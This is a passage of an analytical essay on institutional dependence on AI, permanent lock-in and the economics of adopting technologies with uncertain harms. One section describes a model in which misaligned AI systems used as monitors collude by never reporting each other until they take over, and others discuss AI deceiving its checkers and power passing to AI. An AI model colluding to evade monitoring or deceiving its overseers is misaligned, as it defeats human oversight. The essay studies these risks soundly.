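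After about two weeks the government let trusted American organisations use Mythos again, and about a week later it lifted most of the remaining restrictions. By then Anthropic had added filters that block the Amazon technique in most cases, though it admitted they might also block harmless requests more often. Anthropic also agreed to give the government earlier access to future models that could affect national security, and to share information about misuse. The threat of continued suspension had changed both Anthropic's policies and the model's answers, and customers had no say in either change.

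Anthropic had already introduced a rule that it would keep Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks on the safeguards, and it conceded that this harmed its relations with customers. Those who disliked the rule could use a different model, but anyone who needed Fable in particular had to agree.

It is unclear how much the suspension disrupted people's work. Anthropic apologised for the disruption and said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but that figure doesn't measure how many of them had to stop work. National Law Review warned that companies which had built Fable into their products might face interruptions. ITPro quotes Andrew Bloster, a manager at the software security company Black Duck, as saying that security leaders had become wary of AI services that a supplier can launch and then withdraw from the world market. None of these accounts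 names a customer whose work stopped or estimates the losses.

The damage was probably modest. Fable had been available for only a few days, so hardly anyone could have closed an office or retrained staff because of it, and Anthropic's older models kept working. The benefits agency in its fifth year would have been much worse off if a similar order had taken away its only system for three weeks. Every claim that arrived in the first two weeks would have missed Parliament's one-week deadline. Under the old eight-week deadline, the agency could have waited for the system to return and still had at least five weeks to decide each claim.

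## Whether dependence on AI could become permanent

Most cases of dependence on harmful technologies have ended or look likely to. The last country stopped selling leaded petrol for cars in 2021, the Pentagon replaced Claude in 220 days, and the Post Office expects to be rid of Horizon by 2030. Even a small yearly chance of ending makes an arrangement unlikely to last for many centuries. One with a 1% chance of ending each year has an even chance of lasting 69 years, but only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand. Its yearly chance of ending would have to be about 0.07% for it to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years.

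Earlier dependences ended for ordinary reasons. Substitutes appeared, workers refused to cooperate, investigators noticed the harm, rulers died or changed their minds, and rivals or disasters intervened. The argument that dependence on AI could become permanent is that AI might disable all of these. It has five premises:

1. Institutions rely on AI of every make, so changing supplier does not end the dependence.
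2. People lose the leverage that their labour gave them.
3. AI does the work of noticing and correcting harm.
4. Those in control can preserve their goals without drift.
5. No rival or shock dislodges the arrangement.

### Reliance on AI of every make

The Pentagon relied on AI as much after it removed Claude as before. An institution can change suppliers many times and be no closer to working without AI. People disagree about whether most institutions will soon depend on AI in this way.

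The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that dependence on AI could become permanent. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet. It argues that AI methods, the applications companies build with them, and people's adoption of those applications each advance at their own pace. Narayanan and Kapoor expect large economic and social effects to take decades, during which people and organisations stay in control and a growing share of people's work consists of controlling AI. If they are right, people will also keep some leverage and continue to notice harm themselves.

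Measurements of what AI can do suggest a faster pace. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. On 20 November 2026, METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. They had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, time horizons would reach a working year, or about 2,000 hours, in a little under two years.

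Single estimates of this kind are noisy. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR put one model's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee also points out that the tasks are self-contained, while real work often involves other people and changing goals.

METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure.

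In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but they still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced.

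Both sides can be right, because a model may be able to do a job for years before an institution gives it that job. But some institutions hand over work quickly, as Australia's welfare department did with Robodebt.

Slow adoption would affect when dependence on AI begins more than how long it lasts. Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, similarly separates AI's direction from the speed and scale of its effects. Electricity took decades to spread, and hardly any institution could now work without it. But dependence on electricity has not fixed people's values or kept one group in power, so reliance on AI in general would not be enough for permanent lock-in either.

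### Institutions that no longer need people

Governments and markets serve people partly because they need people. People also steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove the need for people without any sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues think the effect of being needed is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

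In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP. Shops sell the coffee people like because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. If AI does that work, wages shrink, and so does the share of production aimed at what people want. A state that gets most of its taxes from AI profits also has little reason to give its citizens a say.

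Each of these changes makes the others harder to reverse. For example, voters might try to protect jobs by law, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that money to influence politicians and public opinion. In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably on investments or state payments but have little influence over the economy. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities.

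The benefits agency has already lost some of this protection. When 900 assessors read bank statements by hand, a search for opposition donors would have needed many of them to cooperate, and any of them could have refused or told a newspaper. With the AI system, a few officials in another ministry could run that search alone.

People can have political influence without working. Politicians court pensioners, most of whom don't work, because they vote. But pensioners live in countries that still depend on workers, so their influence is weak evidence about a state that needs hardly anyone's labour. No such state has existed, so Kulveit and colleagues have no direct evidence about one either.

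### Resistance

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out resistance. In their account, and in a similar one by Kasirzadeh, all the feedback is positive, so each harmful change encourages the next and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička considers this implausible, because people interpret what is happening to them and act on it. If depositors believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. People who expect AI to make them powerless might likewise act on that belief, by organising early enough to prevent it.

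Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society that comes from the expectation of very advanced AI and may precede the AI itself. Jedlička expects movements for and against AI, and countries that adopt it at different speeds, so the process could branch or reverse. There are already some signs of organised caution. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown in 2026, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed.

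The criticism is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people would not notice and coordinate. They answer that pressures in the economy, politics and culture spread to one another, so people cannot easily use one of these domains to defend the others. But they don't estimate how strong the opposition would be, and Jedlička is right that this could change the result. Timing matters a lot, because a strike works only while somebody needs the strikers. Resistance is therefore a good reason to doubt that the slide is inevitable, but a weaker reason to expect people to reverse it once it is complete.

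### A bargaining model

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, turns the argument about leverage into a mathematical model. Mutualism is a biologist's term for a relationship that benefits both partners. In the model, humans and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. The AI acts as if it had a goal of its own and, in the basic version, gives humans resources only in return for something. Three quantities matter:

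- x_h is the share of resources that humans need to be as well off as they were before AI.
- θ is the AI's independence, the fraction of its full output that it can produce without humans.
- γ is the damage humans can do to the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of its full output.

The main theorem concerns deals that the AI would prefer to a breakdown. Such a deal can leave humans better off than before AI only if

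x_h < 1 − θ + γ.

Without human help, the AI loses 1 − θ, so it will give humans at most that much in return for their help. It will give them at most γ more to avoid a conflict. If (1 − θ) + γ is less than humans need, they end up worse off than before AI, even if everyone bargains peacefully.

Suppose AI makes resources so productive that humans need only 25% of them to live as well as before. If the AI can produce 60% of its output without humans, it will give up as much as 40% of the resources to keep their help, so a deal that leaves humans no worse off is possible. If it can produce 90% without them, it will give up only 10%, which is too little. If humans could also destroy a fifth of its output, the limit would rise to 30%, which is enough. But if the AI's output then grew tenfold and the damage humans could do stayed the same, that damage would be only 2% of output and the limit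 would fall to 12%.

Humans may not get a good deal even when one is possible. An AI with all the bargaining power gives humans either just enough to keep them working or just enough to match what they would have after a breakdown, whichever is better for them. Suppose the AI can produce 60% of its output alone, and keeping humans at work takes 10% of the resources. If a breakdown would reduce humans' welfare by a fifth, they keep 80% of their former welfare. If it would halve their welfare, they keep about 52%, by the formula Mohseni uses for calculations.

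Dependence affects this second figure. Mohseni gives examples of what a breakdown might involve for people, including the costs of fighting and the loss of land, energy and materials. Lost skills and closed offices would add to these losses, so people who had kept a fallback would have less to lose and could hold out for a better deal.

Mohseni assumes, rather than proves, that as AI becomes more capable, it needs people less, bargains better, and loses less from a breakdown, while humans lose more. Most results treat all humans as one party and all AI systems as another. Once the AI is fully independent and humans cannot hurt it, only its concern for them can keep them as well off as before. The concern required approaches perfect alignment as capability grows, but only if the AI's appetite for resources has no limit. Mohseni accepts that an AI that could get what it wanted without taking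 anything from people would leave them no worse off.

Competition between AI systems raises the share that humans get, but never above 1 − θ. Humans also compete with one another. If several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut each other until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. People therefore have leverage only if they control something the AI cannot get elsewhere, such as chips or data centres, and most people do not.

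One of Mohseni's comparisons is with American horses and mules, whose numbers fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Unlike horses, people can organise against their replacement and have some chance of seeing it coming.

Mohseni also gives a reading in which AI never has goals of its own. The other party is then whoever controls the AI, and the controllers' concern for everyone else replaces the AI's concern for humans. θ measures how well a government or company can manage without the rest of the population. This reading fits the benefits agency better, since the officials who searched for donors knew what they wanted and needed only a system that would do it.

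### AI that checks AI

An auditor eventually discovered the donor search. If an AI system did the auditing as well, the people who controlled it could decide what it looked for. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to do too much work, too quickly, for people to oversee closely, so even honest institutions may have to use AI to check AI.

Another of Mohseni's results describes how such checking could fail. Suppose well-behaved AI systems leave 20% of their resources to humans, while misaligned systems leave nothing and so have more to spend on spreading. If monitors catch a misaligned system half the time and take 80% of what it holds, the average penalty is 40%. This is more than the 20% the system gains by leaving nothing to humans, so misaligned systems die out.

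If the monitors come from the same population of AI systems, and the misaligned ones never report each other, monitors catch fewer misaligned systems as those systems spread. Once misaligned systems make up half of the population, the average penalty has dropped to 20%, and beyond that point they take over. If the monitors had caught only 30% to begin with, the tipping point would be about 17% of the population. In the model, independent monitors with a steady detection rate would remove the tipping point.

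*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* calls disempowerment permanent only if humanity has lost both its influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of regaining it. Handing work to AI does not by itself meet that condition, because people who delegate a great deal may still keep the right to decide, a replacement for the system, and institutions able to change the arrangement.

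AI could also make harm easier to notice. An independent AI tool that compared accounts from thousands of post offices might have exposed Horizon's faults years before the High Court did. Harm could stay hidden indefinitely only if the people who benefit from it also controlled the checking and kept such tools from everyone else.

### Preserving a goal

Even a ruler whom nobody can challenge will die, and a successor may reverse their policies. Mary I burned Protestants and ordered everyone in England to attend Catholic Mass, but a few years later she died and her successor, Elizabeth I, outlawed it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes death as a natural limit on how long values persist and argues that AI could remove that limit.

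MacAskill draws on "AGI and Lock-in", by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. Suppose one government dominates the world and wants its constitution to last for ever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it, gives the AGI authority over all military and police AI systems, and stores copies in several places. Working systems may change as they learn, so the government periodically reloads the original AGI to check that they still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

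Storing the original is easier than the rest. Suppose the government keeps copies of the original at five sites, each with a 1% chance of destruction in any year, and replaces lost copies at the end of the year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all five copies in the same year is one in 10 billion for any given year, and about one in 10,000 over a million years. Digital error correction protects against smaller faults in a similar way, by comparing a damaged copy with intact ones and repairing it.

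The result depends heavily on the losses being independent. If there is also a one in 10,000 chance each year of a war that destroys every site, the original has about a 90% chance of surviving a thousand years and almost no chance of surviving a million. Finnveden and colleagues allow for this by claiming only that such an institution would be very stable unless a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action interrupted it.

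MacAskill adds other ways values might outlast a generation. A dictator could live indefinitely, or train an AGI to imitate him and fill the government with copies of it. People could choose the preferences of the AI systems they create, and perhaps of their children, so that later generations would never want to rebel. They might also alter their own minds to make a religious or political belief unshakeable.

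In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson replies that living forever does not keep anyone's values stable. Firms, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age either, but it decays as people modify it and the things around it change. A reader of Forethought's *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* objected that being able to redesign oneself and one's successors would make values less stable, because it offers many new ways to change.

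Reloading the original is a fairly good answer to the examples of firms and nations, because none of them could consult an exact copy of its founders. It is less convincing over long periods, because the original would have to judge cases nobody imagined when it was trained, and newer systems might be clever enough to deceive it. If the government updated the original to keep up, its goals could drift. The plan also requires engineers to give an AGI exactly the goal they intend and to verify that they have succeeded, which they cannot yet do reliably. Holden Karnofsky has argued that digital societies could be stable for billions of years, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he describes his own main discussion of the idea as "pretty hand-wavy".

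### Rivals, disasters and time

MacAskill thinks the future could be stable even though history has been full of upheaval, just as a roulette ball bounces unpredictably and then settles in one slot. Societies might settle once they had invented nearly everything there is to invent and could forecast most natural disasters. One dominant power could keep outsiders from interfering. A lasting balance between several powers could do the same if defence became much easier than attack.

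MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in". It covers effects that might easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably make the future better or worse. These include cases where rulers could change their society but never choose to, and turning points after which much still changes. For example, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world, its government might change many times, but which country dominated could still matter indefinitely.

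A regime could make its power permanent in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure itself for 10 years, uses them to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on, which he calls lock-in escape velocity. If the government has a 10% chance of losing power in each period, its chance of surviving ten periods, or 10,230 years, is 35%, and that chance keeps falling towards zero as more periods pass. If the risk instead halves with each period, its chance of surviving for ever levels off at about 81%. The argument therefore works only if each period in power makes the next one safer. MacAskill gives many examples of leaders entrenching themselves, from medieval crusades to modern governments, but none of a regime that became steadily safer for centuries.

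Hanson doubts that one power will take over. He can easily imagine a world of competing immortals, and notes that bacteria compete all the time, though biologists until recently thought they were immortal. He thinks the only scenario MacAskill offers that might work is one AI rapidly outgrowing everyone else, which he considers unlikely. He adds that even a world power would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years, but this doesn't address concerns about the next thousand.

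Dependence on AI could make an arrangement less durable. A government that rules through one family of AI models might fall if those models failed or an enemy corrupted them. The breakdowns that worry Kim and colleagues could therefore end a dictatorship, though they would also be a disaster for ordinary people.

### A controller's purposes or an AI's

Permanent lock-in could mean that a government or company uses obedient AI to keep its purposes in force, or that AI systems pursue goals that no person chose. These two outcomes call for different remedies. Better alignment makes it less likely that AI will escape everyone's control, but a dictator would also want perfectly obedient AI, because it would never refuse or leak an order.

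*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Whether control has been lost depends on whose goals are considered and at what level. In the benefits case, the ministry got what it wanted, the agency could still pay claims but could not protect its claimants, and the claimants had lost control of their own records. The AI system had gained no control. Chin and colleagues stress that people can lose control without AI gaining it, and that the AI involved can fall far short of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

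A government that rules through AI could eventually lose power to it. Such a government comes to depend on the AI and may lose the officials who could tell whether it was still obeying. Kulveit and colleagues warn that power may in effect pass to AI systems even when people expect a few humans to hold it. Laws do not fully prevent this. Mohseni points out that if an AI enforces the law after people have lost their leverage, what happens to them depends on how much that AI cares about them.

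### What dependence contributes

Dependence alone can make institutions reliant on AI in general, whichever company makes it, once they have lost the staff and procedures for working without it. It also weakens people's bargaining position and can remove the experienced workers who would have noticed harm.

Dependence on AI does not make AI able to run without people. A benefits agency may be unable to operate without its AI system, while the system's supplier still needs engineers, electricians and customers. People would lose their leverage only if AI and robots did nearly all the work, including making the chips they run on. Dependence also does not preserve anyone's goals. The Post Office has relied on Horizon for about 25 years, but it stopped prosecuting postmasters on Horizon's evidence after 13 years.

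Suppose that dependence and better AI made the first three premises certain. If there were a one in five chance that someone could preserve their goals for centuries, and a one in five chance that no rival or shock would then remove them, the chance of permanent lock-in would be 4%. MacAskill would probably put both figures higher and Hanson lower. Both figures are guesses about technology that does not exist yet, while the evidence about lost skills and the expense of leaving a system comes from existing institutions.

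### Locking in good arrangements

Some people would welcome a permanent arrangement if it were a good one. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may turn out to have fixed some liberal values for a very long time, if the country develops superintelligent AI first and builds those values into the institutions that follow. Two rival powers might also benefit if AI enforced a treaty between them, because it could spare them a war. A democracy that refuses to lock anything in risks a fascist movement taking over later.

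In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would make itself safe and then spend centuries working out what a good society is before doing anything irreversible. He acknowledged the paradox that people would have to lock in some institutions to stop anyone from locking in worse ones. Hanson thinks MacAskill underestimates the danger that an authority strong enough to limit competition between nations and protect the reflection could impose its own values permanently. Hanson suspects that many people like the idea because they assume the authority would share their values.

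Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases a debate in which the AI researcher Katja Grace says it would be bad if most of the future went to value systems that produce nothing she considers good. Hanson replies that human values have always changed a great deal and that we should expect them to keep changing. Grace's worry is reasonable, but many governments in 1800 would have felt the same about their own values, and acting on that worry would have locked in slavery. MacAskill fears that moral progress may depend on new generations who grow up without their elders' convictions, and that people who can design their successors will end that progress.

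Even a narrower rule, such as a permanent ban on searching benefit records for political purposes, would require somebody to decide which purposes count as political. If the AI enforcing the ban made that decision and got it wrong, the claimants would have no way to change the rule.

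## When to adopt a technology whose harms are unknown

An institution can avoid depending on an AI system by never adopting it, but it loses the benefits if the system turns out to be safe. It can also wait for more evidence about the harms, or adopt the system now in a way that it can undo. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, beginning with decisions about land.

### Option value

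The best-known analysis is Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's 1974 paper on whether to develop wild land or preserve it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result with the example of a ring road round Paris that would destroy public forest. Planners who keep the forest can still build the road later, but they cannot get the old forest back once they have destroyed it. If they expect to learn more about what the forest is worth, keeping it lets them act on what they learn, a benefit economists call option value.

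Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that option value is never negative, because people who learn more before choosing can still make the choice they would have made anyway. People need not dislike risk for option value to exist, but more information must be coming. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a manual on cost-benefit analysis, points out that people gain nothing by waiting if they cannot resolve their ignorance.

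Suppose the benefits agency is considering a system that would bring it 10 million in each of two periods. There is a 30% chance that the system would also do 50 million of harm in the second period, for a net loss of 40 million in that period. The table shows what each choice is worth, in millions, if the agency acts sensibly on what it knows when the second period begins.

| Choice | First period | Second period if safe (70%) | Second period if harmful (30%) | Expected total |
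|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adopt with no exit | 10 | 10 | −40 | 5 |
| Wait while others reveal the harm | 0 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Adopt with an exit that costs 5 | 10 | 10 | −5 | 15.5 |
| Wait when only the agency's own use would reveal the harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Try the system on 10% of claims, with no exit for those | 1 | 10 | −4 | 6.8 |

If the agency's only options were to adopt now or never, it would adopt, because adopting is worth 5 and never adopting is worth nothing. Waiting is better if other institutions will reveal the harm in the meantime. Under the definition in *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985), the option value here would be 7, the difference between waiting with information on the way and waiting without it. Under the OECD's definition it would be 2, because the OECD counts only the improvement over the best choice the agency could have made at the start. Both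 measures lead to the same decision.

Irreversible adoption can still be right. If no further information about the harm is expected, adopting is worthwhile when the chance of harm is below 40%. If more information is expected, adopting now is better than waiting only if that chance is below 25%.

The answer changes if the agency can leave cheaply. It can then get the first period's benefits and leave if it learns of the harm, so adopting at once is worth more than twice as much as waiting. Adopting at once remains the better choice as long as leaving costs less than about 33 million.

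An agency can learn about the harm by waiting only if others adopt first. If every agency waits, each still faces a 30% chance of harm when the second period begins. Adopting then would lose 5 million on average, so a sensible agency never adopts. A society deciding for all its agencies at once can only wait for other countries to adopt first.

These results are simplest when the choice is all or nothing. When people can commit partly and benefits don't rise in proportion to the commitment, economists have found cases where expecting better information is a reason to commit more. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) argues that such cases are special and probably unimportant in practice.

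### What a pilot has to reveal

The pilot's value of 6.8 million rests on the assumption that it always reveals the harm. Small trials often miss harms that are rare or slow. If the pilot detects a real harm with probability p, and the agency expands whenever the pilot finds nothing, its expected total is

10.8p − 4.

A pilot with an even chance of detecting the harm is worth 1.4 million, which is less than adopting outright. The pilot is better only when p is above 83%.

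If a pilot has less than about a 42% chance of detecting the harm, the agency should not expand after a clean result. Using the system for the second period is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is under 20%. If the pilot would detect the harm one time in five, a clean result lowers that chance from 30% to about 26%, which is still too high.

### Why Acemoglu and Lensman favor gradual adoption

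*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. In its model, every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one, such as generative AI, that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If so, every sector using it suffers damage, and some of them cannot switch back to the old technology.

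Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one lowers the probability that one ever will come. Let μ be the current value of that probability, and λ the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if it is coming. Until one arrives, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, μ starts at 20% and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. If none has arrived, μ is about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40.

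If both technologies suit every sector equally well, a sector should switch when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the gain from using the new technology now, where Q_N and Q_O are the sector's output with the new and the old technology. On the right side, μλ is the current yearly chance of a disaster, and η is the chance that the sector could not go back to the old technology afterwards. The bracket is the permanent loss if the sector is stuck, which equals the old technology's output plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output. The damage is δ times the new technology's output, g_N and g_O are the growth rates with the new and the old technology, and ρ is the discount rate.

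Gradual adoption is best because more sectors meet the condition over time. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and the new technology improves relative to the old one. The sectors where a disaster would do the least damage meet the condition first. If a disaster comes early, few sectors are stuck with the new technology. Adoption usually speeds up later, once society is fairly sure that there will be no disaster.

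In the example, the old technology grows by 2% a year, the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the new technology would be stuck. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years. Caution explains only part of that delay. Acemoglu and Lensman start the two technologies at equal quality, so switching gains nothing at first, and by their rule no sector would switch for about 18 years. A new technology that started well ahead of the old one would spread sooner.

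If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Under the same rule, the first sectors switch sooner, after about nine years, but only about 30% have switched by year 40, compared with 78% at the slower growth rate. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for the slower overall adoption. First, damage grows with the technology's abilities, since better AI can write better disinformation. Second, when growth is nearly as fast as the discount rate, the distant future counts for so much that being stuck with the damage matters far more than a few years' delay. Raising the growth rate from 2.6% to 3.8% multiplies the weight on a stuck sector's net damage by seven.

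This result holds only if the damage exceeds the new technology's output. When the damage is smaller, a stuck sector is still better off, and faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. Whether AI's progress is a reason to slow its adoption therefore depends on how bad the worst uses are, which nobody knows.

Firms in the model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. If growth is 2.6% and a disaster would do damage worth four times a sector's output, the best time for society to switch that sector is about year 40, but a firm that counts half of the damage switches in about year 29. The benefits agency made the same mistake when it counted only part of the harm to its claimants in deciding whether to leave.

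Firms may also adopt the technology in the wrong order, with more dangerous sectors going before safer ones. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. Taxing every sector at the same rate would delay adoption without correcting the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest a "regulatory sandbox", in which less dangerous sectors choose freely when to adopt and the most dangerous ones must wait until a set date. A regulator would need some idea in advance of which sectors are the most dangerous.

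### Gans's reply

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, disputes the assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model that society learns about the danger as time passes, even if nobody uses the technology. Gans calls this lab learning and compares it with learning by doing, in which only real use can reveal a harm. Gans's model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first equals the share of possible adoption that has taken place, so a society that doesn't adopt the technology learns nothing about its harms.

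Suppose a technology brings benefits of 10 per period and has a 30% chance of being harmful, in which case it does 50 of damage in each period of use. Adopting it everywhere loses 5 on average in the first period. But full adoption also reveals whether the technology is harmful, and if society can stop using it at no cost, the second period is worth 7 on average. The average total gain is 2, so adoption is worthwhile. Without learning, society should adopt only if the chance of harm is below 20%. Learning by doing raises that limit to about 33%.

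The results differ when society cannot stop using the technology. In the table, an optimist is someone who would adopt it on present evidence, and a pessimist is someone who would not.

| How people learn of harm | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, and pessimists may adopt faster |
| By study, without using it | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, and pessimists do not change |

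Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, concludes that learning by doing turns the precautionary argument "on its head". That is true when adoption is reversible, but Gans also finds that people who would otherwise adopt everywhere at once have a reason for caution when it is irreversible.

Environmental economists had a similar dispute in the 1980s, after critics pointed out that developing land can itself produce information. Fisher and Hanemann replied by asking whether people can get the information only by developing and, if so, how much development that takes. An oil company may have to drill off the California coast to find out whether there is oil, but it can learn about the environmental damage from biologists without drilling.

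In the benefits agency's example, the best size for a pilot depends heavily on the second question. If even a tiny pilot would reveal the harm, the smallest possible pilot is best. If a pilot on 10% of claims has only a 10% chance of revealing it, as in Gans's model, the agency does best to put about 92% of claims through the system at once. That option is worth 5.08 million, barely more than adopting outright.

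Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption might help people learn or might increase the risk, and they leave both possibilities to later work. They defend their assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. In practice, Gans is also more cautious than the case for faster adoption suggests. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) opposes a pause in AI development but recommends more small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage.

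### Slow, rare and deliberate harms

Gans is right that use reveals harms that are rare, quick and easy to recognise. But the chance of discovery depends on the number of users, not their share of the population. If a harm strikes one household in 10,000, a pilot with 40,000 households has a 98% chance of including at least one case, whether the country has 400,000 claimants or 40 million. A large country can therefore learn about such harms from a small part of its population, while a town with 400 claimants would learn almost nothing even from full adoption.

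When a harm is slow to appear, time matters more than the number of users. If a fairly common harm takes five years to appear, 400 households that start now will reveal it before 400,000 that start in four years. This partly supports Acemoglu and Lensman, because adding users does not speed up discovery. But the five years begin only when somebody starts using the system, so the best way to handle such a harm is to start early with few users and expand late.

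Slow harms also make it riskier to rely on being able to abandon a technology later. Acemoglu and Lensman give each sector a fixed chance of being stuck with the technology, and Gans treats adoption as either reversible or irreversible. But switching costs tend to rise with time, as the benefits agency's did. An agency might therefore adopt a system fully because it would be easy to leave, then find that it can no longer leave easily when the harm appears.

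Laboratory studies and pilots will not reveal harms that arise only once use is widespread, such as the closure of the assessors' college. Early evidence can also make a technology look worse than it turns out to be. Gans suggests that generative AI might demotivate students at first but later give them new and more personal ways to learn, so the results of a short study could delay the adoption of something useful.

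Deliberate harms fit neither model. In both, a period without bad news makes the technology look safer, but officials who search bank statements for opposition donors try to hide it. They may also hold off during a small pilot or while outsiders are watching. If the estimated probability of such misuse was 30%, and a pilot had a 5% chance of exposing it, a clean result would lower the estimate only to about 29%.

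The agency would therefore learn very little about this danger by waiting longer or adopting faster. Rules and access logs would help more. Acemoglu and Lensman note that if regulation can prevent misuse, faster adoption may become the better policy.

### Models with testing and approval

Later work makes testing part of the decision. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a developer can first release an AI system to a limited number of users and then either release it to everyone or withdraw it. The chance that a test with m users produces information is

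(m/κ)^α,

where κ is the number of users needed to be certain of learning something, and α is below 1. If α is one half, a test with a quarter of that number has an even chance of producing information. The first users therefore teach more than later ones, which makes small tests more useful than they are in Gans's model.

Developers in the model test on too many people, or skip the test, because they ignore most of the harm to others and expect less harm than everyone else does. Making them pay for the damage afterwards does not fully correct this, since a developer who expects no damage also expects to pay nothing. The best policy is for a regulator to limit the size of the test and then approve the system or order its withdrawal. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as an example of a company limiting a release to learn.

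Two assumptions make this policy look better than it may be. In the model, the regulator's beliefs are the standard for judging results, so a regulator who is too cautious never counts as mistaken. The model also assumes that the harm in the first period equals the long-run harm plus a random error that averages zero, but a slow harm would nearly always look too small in a short test.

If release is irreversible, Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that the regulator skip testing and permit systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms. But they model irreversibility by giving the second period no weight, so the regulator has no reason to learn. The agency's pilot could not be reversed either, yet it was worth more than adopting outright because the agency had not committed the other 90% of claims.

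Economists still disagree about whether regulators should act before a technology causes harm or after. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that making developers liable for damage works better than advance restrictions in many cases. Guerreiro and colleagues reply that liability works badly when developers are too optimistic, when they cannot afford to pay for a large disaster, or when nobody can trace the damage to a particular system. Slow harms often cannot be traced this way. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, when regulators are unsure how firms learn, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025) favor limits on use that change over time.

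In all these models, a planner or regulator who wants the best result for society makes the decision. The government that searched for opposition donors would have approved the system whatever the tests showed, and it would have been very unlikely to sue itself afterwards.

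## How to keep the ability to withdraw

Collingridge thought that people should make decisions that are easy to correct instead of trying to predict what a new technology will do. Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that a decision is easy to correct when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and fixing it costs little.

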